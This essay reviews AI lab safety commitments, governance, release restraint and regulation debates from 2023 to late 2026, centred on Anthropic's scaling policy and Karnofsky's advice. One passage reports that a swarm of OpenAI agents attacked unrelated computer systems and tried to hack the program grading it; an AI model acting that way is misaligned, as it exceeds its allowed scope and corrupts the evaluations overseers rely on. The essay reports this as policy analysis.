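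But Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking its escape clause. Under the 2024 version, if the company lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it also had to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause. He decided against it because he expected that nobody would be alarmed and other developers would learn they could scrap commitments as soon as the commitments became inconvenient. Other developers could draw the same conclusion from the rewrite, although it took a year, which suggests that changing the policy was not easy.

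Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment. One commenter was astonished that so few of the long replies mentioned how much chief executive Dario Amodei and Karnofsky's household stood to gain from a share offering. That financial interest matters most for Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company, which outsiders cannot check.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a commitment the company would not keep. They also valued the new reporting on internal models. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding similar reports.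 They argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Version 3.0 follows Karnofsky's 2023 advice to keep commitments non-binding, but departs from his suggestion that leading companies promise not to build or deploy anything they cannot convincingly show to be safe. That promise was supposed to come before regulation and help bring it about. Anthropic now makes it depend largely on what its competitors do. Karnofsky says he would have wanted a far less ambitious first version if he had known how people would react to changes, which suggests that the mistake was partly in the original design.

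### Who makes the final decision

When companies make fewer firm commitments, more depends on the people in charge. Karnofsky warned in 2023 that shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous model. He suggested becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, or putting a nonprofit in control, and linked to OpenAI as an example of nonprofit control. He also advised companies to prepare employees and investors for the possibility of holding back a model, because he would not want to make that decision while many of them were angrily asking about the value of their shares.

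OpenAI's board was in a similar position nine months later. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them held shares they would soon be able to sell, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. The directors had not said that a particular model was dangerous, so staff might react differently to a clear safety case. But the episode shows that a board can have the legal power to make an unpopular decision and still be unable to enforce it.

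In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the change, on terms that included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. This is formally a strong safeguard, but the committee could face the same pressure from employees and investors that the board faced in 2023.

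Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on. This status permits its directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to, and only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the two. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, the trust would eventually choose most of the board, though a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent.

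The trust's role in the RSP is limited. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model is safe enough, and the board must consult the trust about changes to the policy but does not need its approval. The trust must approve the decision when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. A veto is useful here because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

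### Giving up sales

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It also gave the company many new shareholders whom it could not screen for their views on safety.

Eleven days later Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according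 to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Karnofsky had worried about angry investors, but these investors did not seem angry. However, Amodei had also proposed legislation that would constrain competitors, and one morning's trading cannot show how shareholders would react to a year's delay. Because the share price rose, the decision is also weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose money, although the company could not have been sure of the reaction beforehand.

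Anthropic's leaders made this decision at their own discretion, without citing an if-then commitment that required it. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without a pledge to pause. It also means that outsiders have no stated condition they can use to predict the next delay. Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not specify what would convince him.

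Companies can also give up revenue by holding back finished models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos earlier in 2026, and in November *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

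These employees want more caution than they expect from their leaders, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's staff forced the board to back down. Their support for caution should make it easier for a company to hold back a dangerous model, though people who object to a release may still be unhappy if their shares fall.

A company gives up less by holding back a model if it can still use the model internally. An unreleased model can write code and help design its successor, which may be worth more to a developer than selling access. It can also do harm from inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It has since promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The RSP also requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding, by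 its own judgment, that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analyzed.

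## Avoiding hype and acceleration while staying competitive

A company that waits before using a new model in its own research gives up some speed. Karnofsky asked for this kind of restraint in 2023, and he also asked companies to avoid hype. Hype, meaning excitement about what AI can do, is different from acceleration. Showing off an existing model on stage creates hype but doesn't make the model more capable. If a company finds a cheaper way to train models, that causes acceleration even if no outsider hears about it. Hype tends to lead to acceleration because excited investors pay for more computing power and researchers.

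### Why go slower

Karnofsky thought everyone would probably be better off if the world took longer to develop transformative AI. His argument has four premises:

1. The world is not ready. In early 2023 alignment research, security and safety standards were all at an early stage, and few people understood the risks.
2. People would use extra time to prepare.
3. Hype draws in money, and too much money too quickly would produce many incautious companies racing to build transformative AI.
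4. One company's restraint can affect the pace of the whole field.

Karnofsky made the points about readiness, time and money in the Cold Takes post. He left the premise about a single company's influence implicit, although advice to individual companies depends on it. He called the overall conclusion his best guess and did not think it was clear-cut.

Dario Amodei disputes that extra time would have been useful in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then" because 2023's models could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about some alignment research. A slowdown in 2023 would also have postponed the more informative models, so researchers would not necessarily have had longer to study them.

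But Karnofsky also wanted time for security and standards, which take years to build. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from a toy to something that changes the world. An extra year in 2023 would have helped slow institutions if they had used it. They might have wasted it, though, since most policymakers, in Amodei's view, were hard to persuade before they could see what AI would do.

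### Four objections

Some people thought in early 2023 that it was already too late to avoid hype. Karnofsky replied that people quickly forget a story once the news dries up, and that investment had "tons of room" to grow. He was wrong about the news, which never dried up, but right about investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the four planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year: about $220 billion by Amazon, up to $205 billion by Alphabet, about $170 billion by Microsoft and up to $145 billion by Meta. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but AI data centers are driving the increase. Most of the money was still to come when Karnofsky wrote, so restraint could still have mattered.

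Others argued that hype is useful because it shows society what is coming. Karnofsky worried that it gives people a skewed picture, because the risk of misaligned AI is hard to understand, while people can easily conclude that AI is powerful and scary and that people like them should be the ones to build it. There is some evidence for both views. Amodei credits Anthropic's Mythos model, and the software flaws it found, with making AI's dangers undeniable to policymakers. But President Trump drew roughly the conclusion Karnofsky feared. In September 2026, Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reported his warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge.

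Another objection is that delay might make the eventual change more sudden. If the world's computing power doubles every two years, a ten-year delay allows five doublings, so the developer of a transformative system could run 32 times as many copies on the first day, and society would have less time to react. Karnofsky acknowledged this argument in a footnote and answered that transformative AI might arrive within ten years anyway, in which case the need to prepare was more urgent. His answer outweighs the objection rather than refuting it. He could have added that investment driven by AI hype now funds much of the world's new computing power, so a company that avoids hype also slows the growth in computing power.

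The last objection, from the "competition" frame, is that the wrong country or company might take the lead. Someone who likes today's balance of power may want transformative AI to arrive before that balance gets worse. Karnofsky agreed that helping a careful company succeed could be a valid reason to accept some acceleration.

### The tightrope

Karnofsky's advice to succeed is in tension with his advice to avoid hype and acceleration. Demos attract investors, breakthrough papers attract researchers, and customers want the most capable model. Companies face these tradeoffs constantly, which is why he called the balance a tightrope.

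Anthropic described the same problem about two weeks later in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that safety researchers need large models because some dangers and some safety methods appear only in those models. Anthropic called its approach a balancing act, because careful researchers' work would suffer if they fell far behind, but they could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology if they pushed too hard.

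A company trying to stay competitive without adding to hype or acceleration has a reason to favor competitiveness. It can see the customers and researchers it would lose by holding back, while the benefit of a slightly slower field goes to everyone and is hard to detect. Each release can therefore look justified, even if the companies together end up moving much faster than any of them wanted.

### The race after ChatGPT

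OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The underlying model was closely related to ones that developers could already pay to use, so the free chat page increased public attention more than it advanced the technology. Competitors still hurried to respond. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft unveiled one for its Bing search engine the next day. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic launched Claude. Karnofsky's post appeared amid these releases.

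Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. This restraint is close to what Karnofsky recommended, but it probably let OpenAI become the household name instead of Anthropic.

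Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot boom, but only by some months. It is therefore much safer to assume that one company can speed up AI development than that one company can slow it down. A single popular product can set off a race, but holding one back delays the race only until another company releases something similar. Restraint delays a race longest when the company is well ahead, which is also when it has the most to gain from a release.

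### What Anthropic told its early supporters

Some early supporters believed that Anthropic had promised more. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, Open Philanthropy's main funder and an early investor in Anthropic, had the impression after talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a similar conversation in late October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but offer the public only second-best ones. It would also wait for someone else to move first.

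The question became contentious in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals on most common tests. One commenter doubted that it advanced the frontier much, since apart from a set of graduate-level science questions, it did not do much better than the original GPT-4 and did worse than a newer version. This defense stopped applying when Anthropic later released models that were plainly ahead.

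An Anthropic employee denied that there had been a promise. He recalled colleagues talking about thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety, but said he had always understood these as general thoughts about strategy. He added that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had since made the strategy more explicit. This is less reassuring now that the company has dropped the policy's implied pledge to pause.

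The public record supports the employee on the narrow point. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress, mostly to explain why it did not publish certain research, but it did not promise to keep its products behind anyone else's. Still, Moskovitz and Gwern describe much the same understanding, so Amodei probably said something that sounded like a policy. Nobody has published a record of the conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether he made a promise or his listeners mistook a loose description of his plans for one. Either way, supporters who cared about acceleration would have been wise to ask for a written commitment.

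### Calls to slow down together

By 2026 many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down without one company having to act alone. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The letter later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

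The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

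Amodei went further in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was already helping to build better AI, which had sped up progress drastically since the summer. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. Amodei proposed three steps:

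- each company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself and has begun working with evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the proposal. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

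On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a new generation normally takes six months to develop, the wait would stretch that to eight or nine months at most, and less in practice because staff could keep working with older models. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait only 14 days, much less than it wants the law to require of every company.

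OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They wanted shared limits on how far AI can surpass people, and they wanted companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit.

Amodei still opposes a pause, arguing that it is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and AI will bring great benefits. He has moved much closer to Karnofsky's 2023 view that the world would gain from more time, but he is far from Geoffrey Miller's call for the companies to shut down.

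### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

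This objection is stronger against a law that covers every model than against the one Amodei proposed in his June essay, which would require testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A high enough threshold would exempt most small custom models. The 60- to 90-day wait would also hurt the leading companies most, since they have the most to gain from using their new models in research. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not want a federal law to stop states from going further or to weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted to protect its position would probably prefer a single weak federal law.

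Sacks has a stronger case about new competitors at the frontier. A start-up trying to catch up would face the same assessments and waits as Anthropic, with less money to cover them. But a rule can help an established company and still reduce risk, so the details of the law matter more than its supporters' motives.

### Whether careful companies need to lead

Amodei justifies staying near the front with what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy it. Amodei says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that similar pressure would spread safety standards.

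Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He argues that this is a poor trade if even the best safety practices are badly inadequate.

Amodei also concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic's history suggests that it can work quite well. When Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its best public model was weaker than GPT-4, yet eleven companies followed with frameworks of their own. Anthropic may need to be near the front for competitors to take notice and for its safety research to be relevant, but this is a weak argument for releasing the most capable model.

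### Publishing the weights

In the LessWrong copy of the post, Karnofsky wrote that he mostly saw open-sourcing models as "negative (or at best neutral)" for the risks that concerned him most. In the current Cold Takes text, he says more mildly that he doesn't "tend to think this is highly beneficial" for those risks, and adds that it could be beneficial in other ways. He also dropped open-sourcing from the examples in the introduction, and now says only that giving everyone access as soon as possible is the wrong framework "for the long run". Neither copy has a dated note about the change.

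Karnofsky retreated from saying that open-sourcing probably does harm to saying that it probably doesn't do much good. But he kept his reasons for concern, writing that it could add to hype and acceleration, make safety standards harder to enforce, and spread access to systems that might one day be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Companies did not follow this advice. Four days after the post, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone leaked them to the public. In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading closed ones. These open-weight models limit what a slowdown among the leaders can achieve. If American companies paused for longer than that gap, anyone might be able to download models as capable as theirs, unless the open-weight developers slowed down too. Developers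 cannot recall published weights, so Karnofsky's worry about enforcement has held up well.

### Attention from governments

In 2023 Karnofsky generally did not want AI companies to urge governments to pay more attention to AI, though he thought relationships with policymakers could be good. Sam Ward objected on LessWrong that governments have at least some incentive to protect the public, while corporations have a long record of ignoring the harm they cause. He cited the East India Company's indifference to millions of deaths in Bengal, as well as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. He wrote that good companies might build some concern for the public into their governance, but that this would not be wholly reliable and most companies would not do it.

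Karnofsky saw some truth in this but thought that premature government involvement also had big downsides. In a follow-up post, he argued that people knew little about the situations governments would face, and that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also feared that governments were too inclined to see AI as a contest between countries. He advised them to build expertise, gather intelligence on AI abroad, fund alignment research and keep their options open.

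Amodei's account of the period partly supports Karnofsky. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early laws could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices, and began asking for stricter rules in 2026. The White House's emphasis on China also bears out Karnofsky's fear about competition between countries. But legislators who start late still need time to write a good law, and Amodei worried in June 2026 that governments' first actions were at least a year behind the technology.

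The companies now constantly seek government attention, with mixed results. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and that they were becoming a political liability.

Karnofsky has moved closer to Ward. In February 2026, when he explained why Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy, he said regulators might conclude from the change that "We can't leave this up to the companies," and he agreed. He was also sad and disappointed at how little interest there was in regulation strong enough to keep the risks low. He did not say that his 2023 advice had been wrong, and it may have been reasonable when the risks were less clear. One reader wished he had made the point more loudly, since it was a single sentence about two thirds of the way through a very long post.
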